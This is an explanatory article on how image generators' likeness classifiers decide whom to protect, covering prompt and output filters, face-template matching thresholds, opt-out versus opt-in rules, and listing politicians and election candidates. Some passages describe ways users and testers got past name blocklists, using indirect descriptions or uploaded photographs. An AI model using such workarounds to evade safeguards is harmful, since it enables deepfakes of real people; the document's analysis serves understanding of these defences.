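# Choosing which people an image generator's likeness classifier protects

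## How a likeness classifier uses a list of people

An image generator makes pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. Its developers train it on a very large number of captioned images, many of which show real people. A generator trained on enough photographs of a politician or an actor can draw that person in places they never visited, doing things they never did. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 image models, OpenAI warned that without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones.

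To stop some of these pictures, companies can use a likeness classifier, which is software that checks an image for the recognisable face of a protected person. The protected list is the set of people whose faces the classifier should catch. Sometimes the list is a file of names and photographs, and somebody had to decide whom to include. Sometimes there is no file, only a general AI model that recognises some faces and misses others. In both cases, the classifier does not protect people outside the list, however accurate it is.

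### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks for a photograph of a named president in handcuffs. Nova Canvas, an Amazon image model with an end-of-life date of September 30, 2026 in AWS's *Nova Canvas* model card, checks requests in two stages (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business). According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), filters first check the prompt and can reject it. If the prompt passes, the model generates a picture. More filters then check the picture, and the customer receives it only if it passes them all. OpenAI's systems follow the same order, with extra checks.

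The first checks are on the text of a request. A name blocklist is a list of words and names used to stop or rewrite a request before the generator makes any image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes such blocklists for an earlier image model, along with classifiers that looked for rule-breaking messages. ChatGPT, which passed requests on to DALL·E 3, could also refuse them. If it accepted a request, it rewrote the prompt to add detail and remove the names of public figures. A request for "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became one for "a political leader" on the same beach. According to the *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI kept both the blocklists and the rewriting for its video generator.

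Our user might avoid names by uploading a photograph of the president and asking the generator to add handcuffs. An upload check examines the photograph before the generator works on it, but checking the photograph alone would not help much here, because neither an ordinary portrait nor a sentence about handcuffs breaks a rule by itself. For Sora, OpenAI therefore gave its filter the upload, the prompt and the output together. Images 2.5 also analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to look for malicious edits.

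The output check runs last, after the image is generated and before the user sees it. A likeness classifier does most of its checking at this stage, where it can detect a face regardless of the prompt's wording.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives some idea of how much each stage contributes. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the company's policies. The prompt check alone would have caught 529 of these, the image check alone 598, and the two together 658, so the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed. In the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it draws, the prompt check caught 222 of 464 bad images and the image check caught 357. These tests covered every policy area, including violence and sexual content, so they show how much a prompt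 check can miss but do not measure how well OpenAI detects likenesses.

Refusing early can also block legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of an image generator with and without refusals by the chat model, using conversations from testers who had tried to defeat the safeguards. With the refusals, the system avoided unsafe output in 97.1% of cases instead of 95.5%, but its score for letting legitimate requests through fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

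### Why blocking names is not enough

OpenAI learned about the weakness of name checks from a 2023 trial. It gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small number of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 images showed public figures. OpenAI said this was less than 2.6% of the total, so the total was probably nearer 135,000.

Some of those images showed people whom nobody had named. A prompt for "a famous pop-star" could produce a real one. Rewriting prompts to remove names did not reliably prevent this, and OpenAI printed three examples in which the early model drew a public figure anyway. One was the beach picture. In another, the rewrite had changed LeBron James to "a professional basketball player" riding in the Kentucky Derby, and in the third it had changed Nelson Mandela to a respected elderly politician in a Black Panther suit. This probably happened because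 the model had learned to associate such descriptions with the famous people who fit them best. OpenAI did not report how many of the 3,500 images arose this way.

Something similar seems to happen with Google's models. A forum member replying to *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?* suggested that even generic prompts like "beautiful woman" often produce faces that resemble famous actors, and that these faces then trigger Google's safety filter.

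Users can also exploit the effect. OpenAI's testers got pictures of well-known people by using key words that pointed to them without naming them. A company could add nicknames, job titles and famous roles to its blocklist, but the list would never be complete, and each addition would block some innocent requests.

Name checks already block innocent requests. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, mkcoder reported that Google's Imagen 3 refused a prompt about the "determined face" of a man named John Smith, with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The error code was the one Google Cloud uses when a prompt mentions a celebrity, though the name is too common to identify anyone in particular.

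After the trial, OpenAI extended its blocklist, added refusals in ChatGPT and built an output classifier to find and remove pictures of public figures.

### Matching a face against the list

The established way to build such a classifier is face matching. Before any user types a prompt, someone collects one or more reference photographs of each listed person, and software converts each photograph into a face template, a string of numbers computed from the face. Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, stores these templates, which AWS calls "face vectors", in searchable collections that contain no pictures.

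For each finished picture, the system then does the following:

1. It finds every face in the picture and crops it out.
2. It computes a template for each face, in the same way as for the reference photographs.
3. It compares that template with the template of every person on the list and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It checks the highest score against the match threshold, the score above which it treats two faces as the same person.
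5. It blocks the picture if any face passes the threshold, and otherwise lets it through.

In symbols, let **x** be the template of the face in the picture and **r**₁ to **r**ₙ the templates on the list. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two templates:

s(**x**, **r**) = (**x** · **r**) / (‖**x**‖ ‖**r**‖)

A score equals 1 when the two vectors being compared point in exactly the same direction. The system blocks the picture when the largest of the n scores is at least the threshold T.

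Suppose T is 0.60, and the face in the handcuffs picture scores 0.72 against the president's reference photograph and no more than 0.31 against anyone else's. The system blocks the picture. If T were 0.75, the picture would pass. If it instead showed a town councillor who is not on the list, the software would have no template of the councillor to compare it with. Even with a perfect likeness, the best score might again be 0.31, and the picture would pass at either setting.

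The operator chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more imperfect likenesses of the president but also blocks more pictures of strangers. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested software from many vendors and charted how the threshold affects the rate of false matches, in which the software wrongly identifies a face as a listed person's. An operator can use such a chart to pick the threshold for a target rate. NIST found that false match rates vary with ethnicity, age and sex, so a single threshold will produce more false matches for some groups than for others. A company also cannot reuse another product's threshold, because each algorithm has its own scale of scores, as NIST noted in a later annex. Strangers also tend to score higher against longer lists, which contain more lookalikes.

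AWS warns that even a 99% similarity score does not guarantee a match. When BuzzFeed News ran the FBI's most-wanted photographs through Amazon's celebrity recogniser, it got 17 matches with celebrities at 95% to 100% confidence, including the guitarist Jerry Garcia and the television painter Bob Ross. Amazon objected to the test. AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search* recommends having people review the results where accuracy matters. Human review is reasonable for a film archive but hard to imagine for an image generator whose users expect a picture within seconds.

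Face matching also misses people. NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors in its tests to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. In at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first, but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. NIST tested photographs of people, whereas a generated face can be slightly wrong in ways that no camera would produce and still fool a viewer. Its error rates therefore do not apply directly to image generators.

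### A stored list or a general model

Google has documented one explicit list. Its Celebrity Recognition service compared faces with "an indexed gallery of celebrities collated by Google" (Google Cloud, *Celebrity recognition*) and returned the name of anyone it matched. Barnes and Schwartz (2019) explained in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* that Google had chosen thousands of people, mostly actors and athletes, and had used licensed images of them. Customers could not add anyone to the list, but celebrities could ask Google to remove them. BSR, a non-profit that assessed the service's effects on human rights, had recommended allowing removal requests.

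Google built this service to help media companies search their footage, and Google Cloud set its shutdown for September 2025. It still shows what an explicit list involves: a company picks the people, obtains photographs and controls who can change the entries. Amazon's recogniser works on a larger scale, with "well over a hundred thousand celebrities" in sports, media, politics and business. Amazon also lets customers build their own face collections, and these can include anyone. A company that wanted to protect the town councillor could do it with one good photograph. (Opting out would work in reverse, however. Leaving a recognition service means coming off its list, while a person who wants an image generator to stop drawing them has to go onto one.)

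Google's image generators have a celebrity filter too, but Google has published much less about it. Google Cloud describes it as detecting a photorealistic representation of a celebrity, and lists one support code for prompts and another for output images. A sample error message for the video generator Veo shows the output code on an uploaded image, so the filter apparently covers uploads as well. In its documentation for the filter, Google does not explain who counts as a celebrity or how the software identifies one, and does not mention any connection to the old gallery. The filter may block a person's likeness even with that person's permission. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer complained that Google's software had blocked a video service based on an artist's photographs, despite a signed licence from the artist.

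The second design uses a general model, trained to interpret both images and text, instead of a gallery. The model checks whether the finished picture breaks the rules. OpenAI's documents from 2025 on describe such a monitor. In the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI called it a multimodal reasoning model, custom-trained to reason about content policies.

If a rule depends on who is in the picture, such a monitor has to identify the person from its training or from clues like a name on a lectern. It therefore protects only the people it happens to recognise. Nobody drew up a list of these people or can print one out, so the only way to find out whether the monitor protects a particular senator is to test it with pictures of the senator.

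An advantage of using a general model is that it can consider context. A face matcher can identify the president in a picture, but it cannot tell a cartoon from a forged arrest photograph. The general model may still misidentify the person. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal said that GPT-4 might correctly recognise someone as a chief executive but attach the wrong name. The same article reported that OpenAI did not want GPT-4 used for facial recognition, and that Microsoft and Google had blocked such use of their own systems. OpenAI has not said whether its safety monitor works under a similar restriction.

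Another possibility is that OpenAI combines the two designs. When it began to allow pictures of adult public figures in 2025, it let those figures opt out. A general model cannot learn from its training who has opted out, so OpenAI must keep some record of them, but it has not disclosed whether that record holds names, photographs or face templates. In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI committed to blocking videos of real people other than users who had consented, but again did not explain how the software would identify them. The Images 2.5 card mentions neither a list of people nor face templates, so it is unclear whether OpenAI uses them.

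OpenAI also gave no method for the classifier that detected public figures in DALL·E 3, although it described its classifier for sexual content down to the choice of image encoder. When it tested the system, it used GPT-4 to put names to faces and had people check the results, but it did not say that the deployed classifier worked the same way. None of these OpenAI documents gives the length or membership of a protected list. The Images 2.5 card has no separate result for likenesses. OpenAI counted "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards.

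## Choosing who decides which people are protected

A company has to decide who may add people to its protected list before anyone collects reference photographs. OpenAI has changed its rule several times since 2023. In July 2026, Meta withdrew an image feature within days of launching it, after performers, agents and at least one politician objected to Meta's rule.

### Four rules

A company can choose which people to protect itself. It can offer an opt-out, which lets users depict people until they object, or require an opt-in, which lets users depict people only after they agree. It can also block depictions of all real people.

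| Rule | Whom it protects | Who does the work | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company picks the names | People its staff think of, probably the most famous first | The company, which researches names and finds photographs | Pictures of listed people, including harmless ones |
| Opt-out | People who object | The person or an agent, who has to hear of the opt-out and apply; the company checks and records requests | Pictures of anyone who objects, including politicians who dislike satire |
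| Opt-in | Everyone who has not agreed | The company, which has to recognise people who have given it nothing; people who want to appear must enrol | Most satire and much news illustration, since few people agree to mockery |
| Blanket block | Every real person | The company | Every picture of a real person, even one who has agreed |

In principle, an opt-in and a blanket block protect far more people than the other rules, but face matching cannot fully enforce either. A company can store face templates for ten thousand celebrities or for everyone who has objected, but not for everyone who has never consented, which is nearly the world's entire population.

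Storing the faces of people who have agreed does not solve this. The unlisted town councillor in the earlier example scored 0.31 against the closest template, and a face the generator had invented could score the same, so the software cannot distinguish the real person from the invented one.

Companies therefore have to rely on other checks as well. They can refuse prompts that name people, restrict uploads of photographs that show people, and use a general model to spot familiar faces in the output, though such a model will mostly recognise famous people. If a user gets the councillor's photograph past the upload check, a strict rule may protect the councillor no better than a short list of celebrities would.

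### From blocking public figures to an opt-out

With DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI tried to prevent the model from producing any picture of a public figure. OpenAI still had to decide who counted as a public figure when it wrote its blocklists.

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and stopped blocking images of adult public figures. It applied the same limits to them as to people in uploaded photographs. It tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and it kept its bans on erotic, hateful and some violent imagery. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

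The default mattered because people made so many images. Kumar (2025), in *The Democratization of AI Image Generation*, estimated that over 130 million people made more than 700 million images in the first week. If only one in a hundred showed a public figure, that would be seven million images in a week when few public figures had probably heard of the opt-out. Kumar listed the choice of an opt-out over an opt-in as one reason to worry about photorealistic deepfakes.

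Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the change in a personal post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang (2025) wrote that OpenAI wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone regardless of status. Its staff did not want to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'" for protection, so they created a list that anyone the models were able to depict could join.

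Jang also argued that people who set safety rules tend to undervalue ordinary uses. They ask whether better memes are worth the risk that someone will use them to hurt people, which requires small pleasures to outweigh hypothetical disasters. They rarely count the jokes and inventions that a ban prevents, because nobody sees them.

### Does an opt-out treat people equally?

Jang's objection to letting staff choose the names has some merit. Employees would probably remember their own country's politicians better than those of Malawi or Nepal, and outsiders could not easily find out whom the employees had forgotten. Some public figures may also like appearing in images that other people generate, and a company that protects them without asking takes that choice away.

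However, an opt-in or a blanket block covering everyone would also spare OpenAI's staff from judging whether a person is important. The argument about importance is a reason to avoid a hand-picked list, but it does not show that an opt-out is the best replacement. To show that, Jang needed the other argument, that pictures of real people are worth having.

An opt-out also probably doesn't remove the judgement. Jang offered it to anyone the models could depict, but OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offers the form to "public figures". If OpenAI accepts only public figures, somebody has to decide who is one. If it accepts anyone the models can depict, the offer covers practically everybody, because a user can upload a photograph of a neighbour. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked what she thought of opt-outs for "normal" figures.

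OpenAI's staff already weigh individual claims about personal data. Anyone can ask the company to remove theirs from ChatGPT's answers, and staff assess each request by balancing privacy against free expression and the public interest. This takes the kind of judgement Jang wanted to avoid, but it also lets the company refuse, for example, a senator who wants ChatGPT to stop mentioning a scandal.

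The more serious inequality is in who applies. About two weeks after the launch, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) commented that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. This was an impression, since outsiders cannot see the list. But if members of a national parliament might not know about the form, a town councillor is even less likely to.

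Film stars have talent agencies, which can learn of a new product once and act for all their clients. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* began as an attempt to write a step-by-step guide, but its reporter concluded that no such guide existed, because the law varies by place and each company has its own policy. The article advised entertainers to talk to their agencies, some of which had already sent OpenAI opt-out notices on behalf of clients for its video generator, Sora. The councillor has to learn of each product alone and repeat the request to every company.

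Proving identity is another difficulty. If a company accepted every objection without checking who sent it, a prankster or a politician's enemies could remove someone else from the generator. But checks take effort and expose more personal data. YouTube asks for a government ID and a short video selfie before it will look for a person's likeness in other people's videos, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. By contrast, a celebrity's agent can probably confirm the client's identity with a phone call.

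OpenAI itself had opposed opt-out proposals for AI training data, citing "significant implementation challenges", as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* pointed out. Those proposals would have required OpenAI to sort out which material it could use, whereas an opt-out for likenesses leaves much of the work to the person in the picture.

OpenAI could settle part of this argument by publishing how many people have opted out, their countries and occupations, and how many requests it refused. If most of those people were American actors, that would suggest that the rule did not work equally in practice, despite its wording.

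### Satire, news and teaching

The case for allowing pictures of public figures is strong. OpenAI said it dropped the old block to allow educational, historical, satirical and political speech. A cartoonist may want to draw a prime minister asleep in a burning house. A teacher may want an illustration of a summit, and a newspaper may want one for a column about a president's tariffs. When OpenAI stripped names from DALL·E 3 prompts, it could remove the subject of such requests and spoil the joke in a cartoon.

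An opt-out protects satire only while its subject tolerates it. Neither the GPT-4o addendum nor the policy page mentions an exception for people in office. A president who objects to satire has staff to fill in the form, so the rule could block satire of the president but not of a councillor without that help. An opt-in would be worse for satirists, since they would need the president's permission in advance.

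The same conflict has reached the US Congress, where the NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI supports, would give all Americans federal rights over their voice and likeness. Freiberger reports in *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes* that more than 16,000 people signed an open letter supporting the bill from SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, but that the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned the draft could suppress satire and other constitutionally protected speech.

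Not everyone accepts satire as a reason for permissive defaults. BGR, replying to Jang, called it problematic that ChatGPT could make deepfakes so easily. It also noted that the actor Scarlett Johansson had condemned a deepfake video against Kanye West, despite the video's political message.

A company can avoid some of this conflict by considering the kind of picture as well as the person. On OpenAI's developer forum, an artist suggested judging traditional fine art separately from photorealistic images of public figures, because a painting is less likely to deceive anyone (tong-118, in *Feature Request*). "Mark G." replied that he had shared the idea with the team but could not promise any change. The distinction would allow the cartoon of the prime minister while still blocking a forged arrest photograph. It would also block photorealistic satire, which can be funny because it looks real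 but can fool people who see it without the caption.

### Sora 2 and the Cranston dispute

OpenAI chose a much stricter rule for video. When it launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, it did not support text-to-video generation of public figures, and it promised to block videos of real people other than users who had consented. Those users enrolled through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters". They decided who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video made with it, including other users' drafts, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

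In practice, users made videos of many celebrities and historical figures without explicit consent. The examples in Michigan Public (2025), including Princess Diana and John F. Kennedy, were all dead people, whom OpenAI handled separately. But the actor Bryan Cranston was alive and had not authorised any use of his likeness when it began to appear.

Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, and in October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with him and the union. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI had strengthened its guardrails for voices and likenesses "when individuals do not opt-in". OpenAI promised all artists, performers and individuals "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sean Astin, the union's president, called opt-in protocols "the only way to do business". United Talent Agency, which represents performers, had described using likenesses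 without consent, credit or compensation as exploitation.

Accounts of Sora 2's original rule on likenesses conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* said Sora 2 launched with an opt-out for celebrities, and reported that Cranston's likeness had appeared although he had opted out. OpenAI's system card, dated the day of the launch, describes an opt-in for living people. Copyright may explain some of the confusion, because eWeek reported an opt-out for copyrighted characters. Any realistic picture of Walter White, the chemistry teacher Cranston played in *Breaking Bad*, is also a picture of Cranston, so a studio and an actor might each have had a reason to object, under different rules.

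OpenAI did not say what it would change, as Tom's Guide noted. If the system card was accurate, the written rule already barred Cranston's likeness, so the change must have been in enforcement. As a famous actor with many photographs online, Cranston should have been one of the easier people to protect. The dispute is good evidence that an opt-in can fail even for people a classifier should recognize. Cranston also had a union that could get OpenAI's attention, while most people have nobody to do that for them.

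OpenAI later relaxed the rule for uploads. By March 2026, Sora users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made with characters, and it still tried to block public figures who had not enrolled. But it now relied on the user's statement instead of the depicted person's own enrolment, so someone whose acquaintance lied might never learn that the video existed. Sora closed on April 26, 2026.

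### OpenAI's rule in late 2026

The new version of OpenAI's general *Usage policies* (2026), which has applied to ChatGPT's images since November 20, 2026, forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". It separately forbids harassment, defamation, impersonation and political campaigning. A user may therefore make an obvious cartoon of a president without consent, but not a fake news photograph. The policy page from July 2025 also prohibits editing pictures of any real person without their explicit consent.

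These are rules for users, and the software does not necessarily block everything they forbid. The generator may still produce a person's likeness unless that person has opted out or the request is a recognised breach of policy. As of late 2026, users need consent for realistic depictions that could mislead, but public figures who want no depictions at all apparently still have to opt out.

Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the card for Images 2.5 mentions the opt-out. It is probably still available, since OpenAI has not announced its withdrawal in either card, but a public figure would be wise to ask OpenAI.

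A public figure can opt out through a form linked from the policy page, or have an agent contact OpenAI. OpenAI does not explain on the page what evidence it wants, how long it takes to act, or whether opting out also stops users from uploading the person's photograph. Someone who finds an offending picture can report it, but it may already have spread.

The usage policies also ban using OpenAI's services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. This ban applies to users and does not prevent OpenAI from keeping its own protected list. Still, the principle behind it fits poorly with a list picked by the company, which could require storing face templates of thousands of people who never agreed to biometric storage. An opt-out has an advantage here because people who ask for protection can agree to the storage at the same time.

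### Meta's Muse and the power of a default

Meta tried an opt-out on a much broader group in early July 2026, when it launched Muse Image, the first image generator from its Superintelligence Labs. Users could mention a public Instagram account in a request, and the generator would use that account's photographs. Meta had opted in all public profiles automatically (TechSpot, *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you*, 2026), so owners who objected had to change a setting (Dent, *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures*, 2026).

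In some ways this opt-out was fairer than OpenAI's, because it did not depend on fame and account holders could use it without an agent. But people still had to know that the setting existed. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reports that Allegra Spender, an independent member of Australia's parliament, opted out immediately, having "just heard" about the tool. Some users also complained that the setting turned itself back on after they had disabled it (Kanchwala, *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool*, 2026). And a setting on an account does not cover every photograph of its owner. People without an Instagram account had no setting to change, even if friends had posted pictures of them publicly.

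Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a large Hollywood talent agency, responded on July 8 that nobody's name, likeness or voice should be used "without clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). SAG-AFTRA and individual actors also objected. Meta backed down within three days, according to *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026).

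Meta conceded that its feature for mentioning public accounts had "missed the mark" and said it was no longer available. The company said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content. Stan's headline suggests that Meta withdrew the whole generator, but Meta's statement described the removal of only this feature, as did Moon (2026) in *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*.

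Meta could have made the feature opt-in, which would have let friends agree to appear in each other's pictures. Removing it protected people who had never heard of the setting, but also ruled out that harmless use. The change was not a general ban on depicting real people, however. If a user can upload a photograph saved from Instagram, removing account mentions only makes the picture less convenient to produce.

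### The British actors' letter

Performers in Britain want protection to be set by law instead of left to each company. On November 30, 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and other actors published an open letter to the UK culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. Their union, Equity, organised it. Equity (2026) had already called on Nandy to introduce "personality rights" after she pledged to tackle abusive and non-consensual images.

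Reports differ on how many people signed the letter. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reported that 5,000 Equity members signed, while Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, put the total above 6,000. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), the Guardian reported "more than two dozen", perhaps because it counted only the well-known names.

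The actors asked for rights over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness for everyone, "whether performer, politician or member of the public". That addresses part of the complaint about opt-outs, since a councillor would have the same legal right as Kate Winslet, though using it might still take money and a lawyer.

The actors' preferred default is less clear. Inquisitr described a right to object to unauthorised replicas, which sounds like an opt-out with legal force. The letter refers to rights that people could use to "prevent malicious digital replicas being made of us", and prevention might require companies to obtain consent first. The word "malicious" leaves some room for satire, but a politician and a cartoonist will often disagree about what is malicious. Parliament or the courts would have to decide, and until they did, a cautious company might block satirical cartoons as well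 as malicious replicas.

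## Listing heads of state, officials and election candidates

A company that picks the names itself needs a test for who belongs on the list. Political office is the easiest test to define. A government has a known set of ministries and parliamentary seats, public records show who holds them, and most terms have dates. Two employees asked to list every member of the Australian parliament should produce the same names, but their lists of famous singers would probably differ.

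Banks have done similar work for years because anti-money-laundering rules require them to look more closely at "politically exposed persons", people whose senior public jobs create opportunities for corruption. OpenSanctions built its database of such people "around the office, not the person", according to its *Politically exposed persons*. The database records each post with its country and dates, and links it to everyone who has held it. When a minister resigns, the post stays in the database and only the holder changes. An image company could use the same structure and add a reference photograph for each holder.

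Governments already publish lists of some of the posts. The European Union's *Prominent public functions at national level, at the level of International Organisations* (2023) sets them out country by country, and Bulgaria's list includes job codes (its prime minister is 1111 9010). Names are harder to get. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *What the papers say*, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, thought that a list of functions "would not be overly onerous" for countries to maintain, but it did not want governments to list the politicians themselves. Someone else has to match people to posts. The Council of Europe's *Politically exposed persons* describes identifying such people as one of the private sector's most recurrent difficulties.

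### Definitions a company could borrow

OpenAI said it aimed to prevent the first version of Sora from generating likenesses of "well-known public figures", but that phrase does not help an employee decide whether a deputy fisheries minister counts.

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy defines public figures more specifically, as "state and national level government officials, political candidates for those offices", people with more than a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. Meta wrote this definition to allow criticism, so public figures get less protection from insults than private people do. An image company would use the same definition to give public figures more protection.

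Meta's older rule was broader. According to Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), the rule covered anyone "elected or assigned through a political process to a government position", which would include a town councillor. Staff proposed limiting it to state, national and supranational government. The older rule and the proposal both covered candidates, including those who lost, for up to 30 days after the election.

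The European Union defines a politically exposed person as someone "who is or has been entrusted with prominent public functions", and lists those functions.

| Definition | Whom it includes | Whom it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's older rule | All elected or politically appointed officials, and candidates | Career officials, unless they are well known |
| Meta's current rule | State and national officials, and candidates for those offices | Local officials and local candidates, unless they are well known |
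| EU anti-money-laundering rule | Ministers and their deputies, legislators, party leaderships, top judges, central bank boards, ambassadors, senior military officers, and heads of local authorities with at least 50,000 inhabitants | Candidates who hold no such post, and ordinary local councillors |

The EU definition reflects the risk of bribery, not the risk of appearing in a fake picture. A member of a court of auditors may be worth bribing, but few people would recognise one in a forged photograph. The EU leaves candidates out because a candidate who has never held office controls no public money, but candidates are obvious targets for fakes during a campaign.

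Neither definition covers election officials well. A realistic picture of a county clerk destroying ballots could mislead many voters, but the clerk is a local official, and the International Compliance Association's *Politically exposed persons* notes that FATF does not intend its term to cover middle-ranking or junior staff. Elsewhere in its harassment policy, Meta lists election officials among the people at heightened risk of offline harm. A sensible rule for image generators might combine the EU's senior political posts, the candidates in Meta's definition, and the election officials in Meta's list of people at risk.

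### How the list grows

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, counts their members. The website of its British group, BGIPU (2026), reports how many countries women lead, which gives a rough number for the top tier. The other numbers in this table are estimates.

| Tier | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state and government | 200 to 400 worldwide | Women lead 28 countries, or 1 in 7, which implies about 196 countries; many have both a head of state and a head of government |
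| Ministers | 4,000 worldwide | Assumes 20 for each country |
| National legislators | 44,000 worldwide | IPU count for 188 parliaments |
| Mayors of municipalities with at least 50,000 people | Fewer than 9,000 in the EU | The EU's population of about 450 million, divided by 50,000 |

The tiers overlap because many ministers also sit in parliament. Even so, adding ministers to a list of leaders makes it roughly ten times longer, and adding legislators makes it roughly ten times longer again.

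The figure for mayors is an upper limit, and the real number must be much lower, since a city of two million people has one mayor and many Europeans live in small towns. But lowering the threshold to 5,000 inhabitants would raise the limit to 90,000. Including ordinary council members would multiply the total again, and including members of regional governments would increase it further.

A list of 44,000 legislators is technically feasible, since Amazon's celebrity recogniser already covers more than twice as many people. Most of the work would be finding good photographs and updating the list after elections.

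### Why candidates are harder to list

Candidates outnumber officeholders. FEC (2026), a table from the US Federal Election Commission, shows 2,213 candidates for the House of Representatives fifteen months into the two-year election cycle, up from 1,650 at the same point in the 2024 cycle. The House has 435 seats, so a company that listed every House candidate in 2026 would need about five times as many entries as one that listed only the members.

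Some candidates also become important suddenly. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, collected headlines from 31 news feeds between May and July 2024, aiming for 25 about each of eight politicians. For Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, they had to invent all 25 by putting his name into headlines about Kamala Harris. They also had to invent 22 of the 25 for Andy Beshear, the governor of Kentucky. Walz became the Democratic candidate for vice-president that August.

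Governors have official portraits, but for a first-time candidate, a company may find only a campaign website and a few social media pictures, some of them heavily edited.

A generator may also be unable to reproduce a new candidate's face. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports a test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, shortly before New York's mayoral election. Neither Grok nor Meta AI produced an accurate likeness of Zohran Mamdani, who went on to win. This limitation gives a newcomer some accidental protection, unless the user can upload a photograph.

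### An example from Ohio

Suppose that a company had decided to protect every major-party candidate for the US House in Ohio in 2026. Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted 78 of them after the filing deadline on February 4: 46 Democrats and 32 Republicans, for 15 seats. If the company borrowed Facebook's 30-day rule for losing candidates, its calendar might look like this:

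1. **February 4:** Filing closes, and the company downloads the names.
2. **February 18:** After two weeks of finding and checking photographs, the company lists all 78 candidates on the same day.
3. **Thirty days after the primary:** It removes the losers, except for any who already hold a listed office. The two parties can have at most 30 nominees for 15 seats, so at least 48 candidates have lost or withdrawn.
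4. **December 3:** It removes the nominees who lost the general election on November 3, again except for office-holders.
5. **January 3, 2027:** The winners' terms begin, according to Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives elections, 2026*, and the company reclassifies them from candidates to members.

Members who lost their seats or retired need a separate rule. EU banks must treat politicians as politically exposed for at least 12 months after they leave office, according to First AML's *PEPs under AMLR, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 vs UK MLR2017*. If the company used the same 12-month minimum, a member who left on January 3, 2027 would stay on the list until at least January 3, 2028.

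Most of the 78 entries would therefore be useful for only a few months. The company would also need a different calendar for each state. In Louisiana, for example, 32 candidates filed for six seats by the February 13 deadline. The names are easy to get from official registers. The Tennessee Secretary of State's *Candidate Lists* page has spreadsheets for governor, both houses of Congress and the state senate. The company would still have to find a reliable photograph of each candidate.

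Covering only close races could save work. Ballotpedia's *U.S. House battlegrounds, 2026* identifies 42, so the list would include about 84 major-party nominees instead of more than 2,000 candidates. But no one would be protected as a candidate in the other 393 races, and a fake can humiliate a candidate even when the result is certain.

### What image companies did in 2024

DALL·E's existing guardrails against depicting real people also covered candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. OpenAI did not report how many such requests succeeded, and gave no number for congressional candidates.

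Greene and colleagues tested three companies' image generators from outside. They turned headlines into 400 prompts, each asking for a photograph of a named politician, and sent them all every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 15%, and StarryAI, a smaller art-focused service, blocked none. OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it accepted, and only 1% of those still named a politician afterward, an effect the 17% doesn't include.

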